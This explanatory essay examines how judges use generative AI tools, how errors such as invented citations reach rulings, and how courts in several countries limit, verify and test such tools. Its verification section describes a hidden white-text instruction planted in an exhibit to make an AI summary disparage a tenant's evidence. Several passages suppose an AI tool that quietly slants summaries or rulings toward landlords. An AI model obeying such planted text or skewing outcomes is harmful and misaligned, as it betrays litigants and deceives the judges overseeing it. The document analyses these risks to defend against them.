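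This is weak evidence that the decisions were as good. It covers only 259 judges, who supplied the opinions themselves, and one of the researchers' statistical tests cannot rule out that the tool had no effect. Kim and colleagues found that models overrate answers containing mistakes they share, which is also a concern here because a GPT model graded opinions written with help from another GPT model. More importantly, GPT-5-mini compared the opinions with each other rather than with the case files, so an opinion that omitted a crucial exhibit could still score well.

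### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are more informative about delegation. The researchers used an LLM to classify what judges wanted from the tool. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what the text should say and wanted help writing, editing or formatting it. In roughly another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work by asking how to rule, asking for the reasoning, or requesting an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked what the fate of the case should be.

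The classifier covered only the judges' prompts, not the answers or the eventual rulings, so some judges may have asked how to rule and then rejected the answer. Even so, one prompt in five is a lot for a group in which most judges had taken a course on the tool's risks. In the American survey by Jaitley and colleagues, hardly any judges reported using AI to "make decisions". The countries and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but judges may also not see asking for a draft opinion as handing over a decision.

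Judges given targeted training used the tool more for improving text and summarising documents than judges given the tool with only generic training. They used it less for open-ended legal questions, which their course had described as especially prone to hallucination. Mehmood and colleagues regard this as a move towards safer uses. That is probably right for improving text, where the judge can compare the new version with her own. It is less clear for summaries, because an omission gives the judge nothing on the screen to check, whereas a false answer to a legal question does.

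The judges did not become dependent on JudgeGPT itself. Active users peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. Those who stopped using it may have gone back to working without AI, or moved to newer chatbots whose logs researchers can't see.

### Errors that reached published decisions

In 2025, two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, had to correct AI-generated errors in their own filings. Wingate's case was a challenge to the Mississippi education board's teaching policies, and Neals's was a class action by investors. According to Wu, the documents cited cases that did not exist, misstated what a plaintiff had alleged and attributed false quotations to plaintiffs. The lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, which the judges blamed on a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

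Wu does not describe how either judge reviewed the work. None of the errors required legal insight to detect, and anyone who looked up the citations or compared the quotations with the plaintiffs' own filings would have found them. It seems that either nobody made these checks before the documents went out, or somebody made them carelessly.

Having other people between the AI and the judge may have contributed to the error. A judge who reviews a clerk's draft probably looks for the mistakes that clerks make, such as reading a precedent too broadly. She has little reason to suspect that her clerk invented a case, so if the clerk used an LLM without telling her, she probably won't check for invented cases. Neals later banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers, but the ban solves the problem only if his staff comply.

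A Quebec decision raised similar questions in March 2026, when the newspaper La Presse reported that the ruling referred to case law that did not exist. Global News describes AI use as possible but not established. Its account doesn't explain what checks the judge made, so the episode shows only that the false references weren't caught. The episode helped create a sense of urgency among Quebec's courts, which have since adopted joint guidelines.

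These incidents are a poor guide to how often AI leads judges into error. A citation to a nonexistent case is easy to prove and embarrassing enough to make the news. If a draft had cited real cases and given the landlord's evidence slightly too much weight, the lawyers might have appealed, but nobody would have traced the problem to a chatbot.

### How much a judge's review has to catch

Suppose an AI tool's draft orders reach the wrong result in 4 of every 100 deposit disputes, while a judge working alone gets 3 wrong. If the judge signs every draft without reading it, the court makes one more mistake per 100 cases than before. Her review has to do better than make up that difference. Let $c$ be the share of wrong drafts that she corrects, and $a$ the number of correct drafts per 100 cases that she changes into wrong ones. Her review beats working alone only if

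$$4(1-c)+a<3,\quad\text{so}\quad c>\frac{1+a}{4}$$

If the judge never spoils a correct draft, she has to catch more than 25% of the wrong ones. If she spoils a correct draft in one of every 200 cases, she has to catch more than 37.5%, and if she does so in one of every 100, more than 50%.

Catching a quarter of the errors may be harder than it sounds, depending on which errors they are. Suppose three of the four wrong drafts are in the same three cases the judge would have got wrong by herself, perhaps because the model learned a common misreading from published opinions. She can then recognise only the fourth as wrong. She catches a quarter of the errors, and the court ends up with three mistakes, just as it would have without the tool. The tool might still be worthwhile if the drafts save time, but the court's orders would be no more reliable than if the judge had worked alone.

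Loss of practice would distort the comparison. If years of using the tool raised judges' unaided error rate from 3 to 4 in 100, catching any errors at all would make the tool look beneficial. A court should therefore record its judges' unaided error rate before it introduces the drafts.

The court could then measure what share of errors judges catch by planting some in drafts for closed cases and asking judges to review the drafts as usual. The test would have to be fairly large. If judges caught 14 of 40 planted errors, or 35%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%, so the court still wouldn't know whether they were above the threshold. Judges who know about the test would probably also read more carefully than usual.

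### Why reliance may rise in hard cases

Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to LLMs most when a legal question is hard. They base this on a 1984 theory by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, which holds that the disputes that reach a judgment are not typical, because parties tend to settle clear cases and fight over close ones. Similarly, a judge has little need for an LLM when the answer is obvious, but may try one when her usual methods have failed. Kevin Newsom, the judge who asked LLMs about the trampoline, did so after hours of thought and an unhelpful search through dictionaries.

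If this is right, judges would use the tool where it is least reliable and where they are least able to check it. A judge who is unsure has no answer of their own to help them recognise a bad one, and is probably easier to anchor to the tool's answer.

An average can hide the problem. Suppose 80 of the same 100 deposit disputes are easy and 20 are hard, and the judge catches half of the wrong drafts in easy cases but only a tenth in hard ones.

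| Expected wrong results | 80 easy cases | 20 hard cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Drafts before review | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Drafts after review | 0.8 | 2.16 | 2.96 |

Across all the cases, the judge catches 26% of the errors, just enough to do better than she would alone. But all of the improvement comes from the easy cases, and she does worse on the hard ones. If she used drafts only in hard cases, as Nielsen and colleagues fear, the total would rise to 3.36. The vendor could still truthfully advertise a 4% error rate, even though the rate would be 12% in the cases where she used the tool.

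Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their hypothesis on judges. They cite a laboratory study in which people planning trips relied more on AI when they were uncertain, and research on child protection workers who did the same with an algorithm's advice. Some judges do the opposite. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge, told Wu that after deciding a case, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling if he knows that area of law particularly well. This is sensible because those are the drafts he is best placed to correct. Other judges may be less disciplined, and a court could find out by checking whether its judges use the tool more in difficult cases.

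### Changing what the judge sees

Nielsen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the chat window, which shows one answer from one model and no sign that the same question might have produced a different answer. They recommend interfaces that make errors easier to notice and correct. They are developing some themselves, so they have a stake in this recommendation.

One of the tools they recommend, ChainForge, sends a question to several models many times and saves every prompt and answer. In March 2025 they used it to ask again whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. GPT-4 said or leaned yes all ten times, and Google's Gemini 1.5 leaned no all ten times. A judge who asked only one of these models, even ten times, would have seen no disagreement. Comparing models can show a judge that a question is unsettled, but agreement between them would not prove they were right.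 Nielsen and colleagues cite evidence that consistent wrong answers can make people doubt their own correct beliefs, so showing a judge fifty matching answers could increase over-reliance.

Another tool addresses omissions by keeping the whole document on the screen instead of summarizing it, and it shows the less important words in a lighter shade. The tenant's letter about the leak would still be there, although a hurried judge might skip it if it were pale grey. In some experiments with tools that highlight text or vary its shade, people finished reading tasks up to 30% faster. A third tool, CorpusStudio, helps with drafting by finding similar sentences in earlier documents, so the writer sees how others have phrased a point but doesn't start from a finished draft. Nielsen and colleagues say the benefits of these newer tools for legal work still need to be confirmed.

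They are also wary of the popular advice to have a chatbot give the strongest arguments for both sides. An uncertain judge could still be anchored by whatever the chatbot produces. The risk should be smaller if she has already reached a view, and software could enforce that order by hiding the tool's answer until she has recorded a provisional ruling and a sentence or two of reasons.

In the deposit example, suppose the judge's 3 mistakes and the tool's 4 are in different cases, and each case has only two possible results. They would then disagree in 7 cases out of 100. If the judge reviews those 7 and gets 5 right, the court makes 2 mistakes instead of the 3 she would have made alone. This procedure would save no time, because she must decide every case before she sees the tool's answer, so it suits evictions better than a backlog of small claims. The software would also record each time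 she changed her mind after seeing the answer, and reviewers could check whether the change was for the better.

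## The limits courts have set and what each one guards against

Courts have mostly tried to control over-reliance by telling judges what they may not ask an AI tool to do and what they must check afterwards. Such rules are recent. In a 2023 survey of people who work in justice systems, 44% used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training on AI. UNESCO (2024) published these figures with a draft of its own guidelines for courts, which it completed in December 2025. Courts that have since written rules usually combine several kinds of limit, because each kind catches only some failures.

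### Bans on certain tasks

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in October. Under the statement, as quoted by the news site Legal Cheek, no AI tool may decide the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, had already told a parliamentary committee that the plan was for AI to do "the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026).

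A ban on deciding is the most direct answer to misalignment and unpredictability, because a system that doesn't decide cases cannot decide them wrongly. But the word "displace" is hard to apply. In 2023, Birss became the first judge known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He defended this by saying that the tool did a task he was about to do himself, and that he knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version of it. By that test, judges can have AI write out law they already know, but if they ask for the same paragraph without knowing the answer, they have let the tool do the reasoning, even if the resulting judgment is identical.

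Sir Geoffrey Vos, whom Birss is replacing as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, has said that the public will probably come to accept decisions made by AI. In a May 2026 speech, excerpted in Inner Temple Library's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), he also predicted that AI will be used "in every aspect" of judges' work. Vos and Birss could both be right, since Birss was only setting a rule for now. But public acceptance would be weak evidence that an AI judge is aligned. In the invented court where landlords won nearly every close case, each losing tenant received a plausible ruling and 98% of them never appealed, so people might have accepted that system for years.

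Quebec's courts set the limit at an earlier stage. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which all the province's courts adopted in 2026, advises judges against using generative AI for "substantive legal reasoning" (in Global News' translation), for assessing evidence or for drafting the analytical parts of a decision. Judges must not use AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, interpret the relevance of facts or formulate the reasons. The word "effect" covers a judge who only meant to consult a tool but ended up following it. However, the courts describe the guidelines as recommendations, and a judge may not realise that a tool has had this effect.

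The guidelines also allow an AI tool to report what someone said or wrote, and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. This is a good distinction, but any summary has to leave something out. If a tool omits a tenant's letter about a leak, the letter is in effect treated as irrelevant. For chronologies, the Quebec courts avoid this problem by having the judge identify the facts first, so the tool only puts them in order. This removes the risk of the tool leaving something out unnoticed, but it also removes most of the time savings.

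Courts disagree about whether judges should use AI for legal research. Irish Legal News' *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks* reports that Irish judges may use AI to summarise information but should not use it for legal research or analysis. In India, the Gujarat High Court prohibits AI for drafting orders and for sentencing but permits it for research and drafting support, according to a Deccan Herald opinion article by researchers who study technology in courts. The article warns that even asking AI to improve a judgment's language can change its substance. The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for its district courts bars the use of AI tools to produce findings, orders or judgments under any circumstances.

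The main objection to using AI for legal research is that it can invent authorities. That objection could become outdated quickly, because invented authorities are less of a problem when a tool links to a database of real cases. The objection to letting AI decide cases depends less on the state of the technology, because a system that cites only real cases can still be biased, for example in favour of landlords.

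The US federal courts have taken a milder approach. Their interim guidance from July 2025 cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI. It also recommends particular care with novel legal questions, which fits the worry that judges will turn to AI most when a question is hard.

### Asking AI to find weaknesses in a draft ruling

The English and Quebec rules lead to opposite results when a judge has written a ruling and wants AI to criticise it. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that Birss uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies. He said the tool is not always right but often finds ways to make the text clearer. Sarah Smith, a trial judge in Illinois, goes further by using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to test her rulings against case law and identify weaknesses, according to the National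 Law Review.

Under Quebec's guidelines, judges may use AI to correct the language of their own texts, except draft judgments, which they should not give to an AI tool at all. An optional checklist attached to the guidelines also advises against asking AI to assess credibility or coherence, although this may refer to a witness's account rather than the judge's own argument.

The difference is partly practical, because a draft judgment is secret and the Quebec courts say they do not yet have an approved, secure tool, while the English judiciary does. If Quebec acquired one, the secrecy objection would mostly disappear. The objection to AI doing legal reasoning would remain, since finding a flaw in a legal argument is legal reasoning. But the judge in this case has already decided and written her reasons. She can look up any precedent the tool cites and ignore its criticism if it is wrong,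 so she has not delegated the decision.

A misaligned tool could still do some harm. Suppose a judge writes rulings in 100 close deposit disputes, 50 for each side. The tool objects to 40% of the rulings for tenants and 10% of those for landlords, and the judge changes her mind after a quarter of the objections. On average, 5 tenants and 1.25 landlords then lose cases they would have won, so landlords end up with about 54 wins instead of 50. If the tool decided the cases itself and always ruled for landlords, they would win all 100. The slant would also be easier to spot when the tool only objects, because a log would show 20 objections to rulings for tenants and only 5 to those for landlords.

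The Quebec rule prevents this modest harm but removes a way to catch the judge's own mistakes, such as overlooking a binding precedent that neither side's lawyer mentioned. The English approach seems better for this task, provided the judge writes the ruling first and the court keeps a record of the objections.

### Duties to verify

The English position statement requires the responsible judge to have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. The Quebec guidelines require the judge to verify outputs by going back to her own notes, the recording, the source document or the original decision, depending on the task.

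This is a good defence against invented authorities, as long as the judge checks a source other than the tool. In the South African case *Mavundla v MEC*, lawyers cited nine cases, only two of which existed. Judge Bezuidenhout entered one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT, which confirmed that the case existed and was relevant. Neither claim was true, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. The experiment dates from about January 2025. A current model that searches the web might do better, but a model that invents a case can still wrongly confirm that it exists.

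In another South African case, *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman contrasted using AI for assistance with using it as a "decision-maker or verifier of last instance". Including verifiers matters because a ban on AI decisions alone would not stop a judge from reaching her own decision and then relying on an AI tool for the final check of its citations and figures. If the tool misses an error, nobody else is likely to catch it before the ruling is issued.

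A duty to verify output protects much less against omissions and slanted emphasis, because a judge can reliably find these only by reading the whole file. The Quebec courts acknowledge that checking the output can cancel out the time a tool saves.

The parties can also interfere with a tool. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* describes an October 2025 revision of the English guidance for judges that warns about "white text", which a person cannot see against a white page but an AI tool can read. A landlord could hide an instruction in an exhibit telling the tool to describe the tenant's evidence as unreliable. The tool might then produce a slanted summary even if its developer had trained it well. The Quebec guidelines address this by telling judges to check the content, origin and format of the parties' documents before uploading them. Software that automatically strips out hidden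 text could be more reliable than a check by a busy judge.

### Disclosure

Smith has published an addendum to her standing order explaining how she uses AI. She calls it a "productivity tool" for jobs such as editing and summarising, and says her decisions are "never delegated to AI". She already required lawyers to tell their opponents when they had used AI for certain tasks, and thought it would be unfair to expect less of herself.

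A general statement like this lets lawyers raise concerns about a judge's practice before their case begins, but a tenant cannot learn from it whether AI summarised her file. Its accuracy also depends on how well the judge understands her own habits, and a judge who has been anchored by a draft may sincerely believe she decided alone.

A South African judge made a more specific disclosure in *Absa Bank v Masina*. The bank wanted to repossess a car, and the borrower, Masina, argued that the bank had failed to credit some of his payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile Masina's payment records with the bank's ledger, checked the result and concluded that the bank had credited the payments. Because the judgment identifies the exact calculation ChatGPT was used for, Masina could have an accountant redo it.

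This was assistance under Opperman's distinction if the judge's check was thorough. The task suited the tool, because anyone can compare a list of payments with a ledger. But Masina apparently learned about the reconciliation only from the judgment, when he had already lost. The judge could have sent it to both sides first and asked for corrections, much as parties to an AI-led arbitration can comment on the summaries. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, told ITWeb that judges who use AI to resolve a dispute about evidence should also keep a record of what they submitted, what the AI produced, which model they used and how they checked the output. Without such a record, an appeal court would have to rely on the judge's own account of how the AI was used.

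In England, proposed rules for witnesses are stricter than anything that applies to judges. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended in October 2026 that witnesses of fact declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that "influence" includes affecting which facts a person selects, even if the person writes every word. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that judges' use of AI was outside the council's remit.

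Few judges who use AI could honestly declare that it had no influence, because a useful summary is supposed to influence them. A more workable rule would require judges to disclose AI use whenever the output bears on a disputed issue. They would have to disclose using it for the reconciliation in Masina's case or the meaning of "ordinary wear", but not for correcting a comma.

### Approved tools only

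New York's courts allow judges and staff to use only AI tools the court system has approved, and require them all to take training, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. The policy treats even public court records as confidential, because a judge may later seal a case. Lists of approved tools are mainly meant to protect confidentiality, but they also give a court some bargaining power over vendors. A court system that buys for thousands of users can demand advance notice of updates, which a judge with a personal ChatGPT account can't do.

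The Superior Court of Québec tried a stricter version in a pilot that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, before the four courts issued their joint guidelines. It gave 22 volunteer judges nine AI assistants, each configured for one job, such as translation or finding a provision of the Civil Code. According to the court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025), the assistants automatically decline requests outside their scope, including requests to interpret texts, give legal opinions or draft judgments. A refusal built into the tool still applies when a tired judge forgets the guidelines. But it can fail if the judge words a forbidden request like a permitted one, for example by asking a writing assistant to make a weak paragraph "more convincing".

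Vendors can still influence AI tools after a court has approved them. The Superior Court of Québec's framework stated that the data would stay exclusively in Canada, but its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that the court could not fully guarantee this. Although the court had chosen the tools, written their instructions and trained the judges, an update to Microsoft's platform partway through the pilot changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test everything again before continuing. The court now plans to build its own technical expertise so that it depends less on outside partners.

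The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* reports a related warning from Dame Victoria Sharp, one of England's most senior judges. She sees the risk in standardised prompts and summaries, and eventually standardised outcomes, rather than in a sudden takeover. She thinks a court could stay formally independent while relying on technology it "cannot inspect, challenge or control". An approved list could make this worse, because it gives every judge the same model. A court could reduce that risk by approving models from at least two developers, although models from different developers also share some errors.

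### Testing and central oversight

In England, one steering group will be the "sole route for oversight" of the development, piloting and use of AI tools, and judges can take concerns to it. A judge who sees five AI summaries that slightly favour landlords will probably think nothing of it, but a group that receives reports from 300 judges might notice a pattern. For this to work, judges must report small oddities as well as serious problems.

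HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, says in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) that it tests, reviews and monitors every AI tool before and after introducing it. It also wants people to be able to contest an AI system's outputs. These commitments are sensible, but their value depends on what the tests measure. For example, a test that counts transcription errors would not show whether a summary favours one side.

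The Quebec pilot shows what a careful court currently tests. Staff wrote 90 artificial questions and scored the answers. The writing and translation assistants averaged between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10, and the legal research assistants between 7.8 and 9.0. Staff also found that the citation assistant had invented something, which is a good reason to run such tests. But if the court divided the questions evenly among the nine assistants, each answered only ten. By the calculation used earlier for matched pairs, ten correct answers out of ten would still be consistent with an error rate of 26%.

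The court also surveyed the judges, and none of the 19 who replied reported that AI had influenced a decision. This may well be accurate, since the tools were confined to preparatory work, but it is weak evidence because people are often unaware of being anchored. Under the pilot's framework, the court would monitor reliability, errors, user satisfaction and usefulness to the judges. A tool that flattered judges and slightly favoured landlords could do well on all of these. Testing the tool on matched files that differ only in the parties' roles or resources would reveal more about the tool's aims.

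The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring evidence about the system itself. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they are meant for similar use in out-of-court disputes. Developers will have to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and design these systems so that the people overseeing them can guard against automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

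The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk because, for instance, they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. A tool that checks completed judgments might therefore be exempt. For systems the Act covers, the developer will usually assess its own compliance. Accuracy is hard to define in the close cases that matter most, so a slanted system could meet the requirements if the developer tested it mainly on easy cases.

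None of these rules requires a developer or court to show that a system aims to decide according to law. The English and Quebec rules rely mainly on a responsible human. That makes sense while AI only assists, because a judge who actually decides for herself can make up for a tool's wrong aims. Relying on a responsible human would not be enough if courts relaxed the bans, because a judge can take responsibility for a system's aims without being able to discover them.

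Courts could gather the missing evidence before they need it. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho, 2026) starts from a demonstration by Adam Unikowsky, the Supreme Court advocate who had earlier tested Claude on the Court's cases. Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued and had it answer the justices' actual questions. Many answers sounded plausible, but Claude sometimes missed the point of a question, and the audio needed substantial editing.

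Demonstrations like this show what a model can do when it performs well. Courts could use a shared testing program to measure how often it fails. The program would need closed case files that developers have never seen, versions of those files with legally irrelevant details changed, and blind comparisons with human judges. Courts would also have to publish the failures and repeat the tests after every update. A small court could not afford this alone, but dozens of courts could share the cost.

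### Pilots with consent and an appeal to a human

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, the American legal commentator David Lat suggests a pilot in which AI would decide minor disputes, provided that all parties agree and can appeal to a human judge. He uses his own traffic ticket as an example. He received it in January, was still waiting for his trial when he wrote, and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

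This proposal fits the earlier conclusion that the argument for excluding AI is weakest when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, since a court can refund a fine. Consent also addresses the objection to having a machine imposed on people, and the appeal can correct errors that a driver notices and cares enough to challenge.

Neither safeguard shows whether the system is aligned. A driver who consents knows that the ruling will be fast but cannot tell whether the system upholds tickets too readily. Many drivers would pay a small fine rather than appeal. If the alternative is waiting months for a trial, the delay also pressures them to consent. Unlike the driver, the city that issues the tickets would appear before the system thousands of times and could learn which arguments succeed.

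A better pilot would have a human judge also decide every case, without seeing the AI's ruling. In 400 tickets, the two might disagree about 40. If the AI favoured the city in 32 of these and the judge did in only 8, the court would have good reason to investigate, even before anyone determined who was right. Experienced judges could then read the 40 files without knowing which ruling came from the AI. Deciding each case twice would cost more than the present system, but only during the pilot.

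Lat's plan would also conflict with draft Council of Europe guidelines, which guarantee access to a human judge and state that generative AI output is never binding. Under his plan, the AI's ruling takes effect unless somebody appeals. The plan could fit the guidelines if the ruling were only a proposal that became binding once both sides had read and accepted it, as in a settlement.

Canada's Federal Court, by contrast, told Canadian Lawyer that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public. Two parties can consent to an AI judge for their own dispute, but a court that adopts one also affects people who were never asked, such as a driver who settles because of how the system treated others. Public consultation gives those people a say, though most could judge the system only from whatever test results the court published.

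### How a breach would come to light

So far, outsiders have discovered AI use mainly through invented citations. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award by labour arbitrator Michel Jeanniot. According to The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, he cited precedents that did not exist and probably came from AI, and Judge Martin Sheehan ruled that an arbitrator cannot delegate the power to decide. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, adds that the court also considered an AI's rigid logic incompatible with exercising discretion. That concern would apply even if every citation had been real, but the AI use might then have gone unnoticed.

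This method of detection will get worse as models improve. Suppose a country bans AI-written reasons and its judges break the ban in 200 rulings a year. If 10% of those rulings cite an invented case and lawyers spot half of them, 10 breaches become public. If a newer model invents cases in only 1% of the rulings, the number falls to one. Judges would be breaking the ban as often as before, but it would look as though nearly all of them had stopped.

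A judge can also unknowingly breach a rule if a clerk passes off an AI draft as his own work. Only three of the Canadian courts that answered Canadian Lawyer's survey said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI.

Checking logs is more reliable than waiting for mistakes. Logs from Pakistan's JudgeGPT showed that judges handed over substantive work in about a fifth of their prompts, which no reader could have learned from the published rulings. But logs also record what a judge was thinking before she decided. A chief justice or ministry with access to them could put pressure on her, so the Superior Court of Québec kept its judges' conversations private from both. That protects judicial independence but prevents the court from checking whether judges followed the rules. As a compromise, software could sort the prompts by type and publish only court-wide totals, though these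 would not include a judge's use of a chatbot on her own phone.

The Kerala High Court requires its district courts to record each use of an AI tool and how a person verified the result. This gives inspectors a record to examine, although a judge who deliberately breaks the rules is unlikely to record the violation.

The Quebec checklist includes a more promising measure, a question about whether judges formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. If the ruling were later questioned, a dated note would show whether the judge had already decided for the landlord or changed her mind after reading the AI's answer. A court could have a small panel of judges compare these notes with the final rulings in a random sample of cases, which would keep the notes within the judiciary. For now, the checklist is optional and no one inspects the notes.
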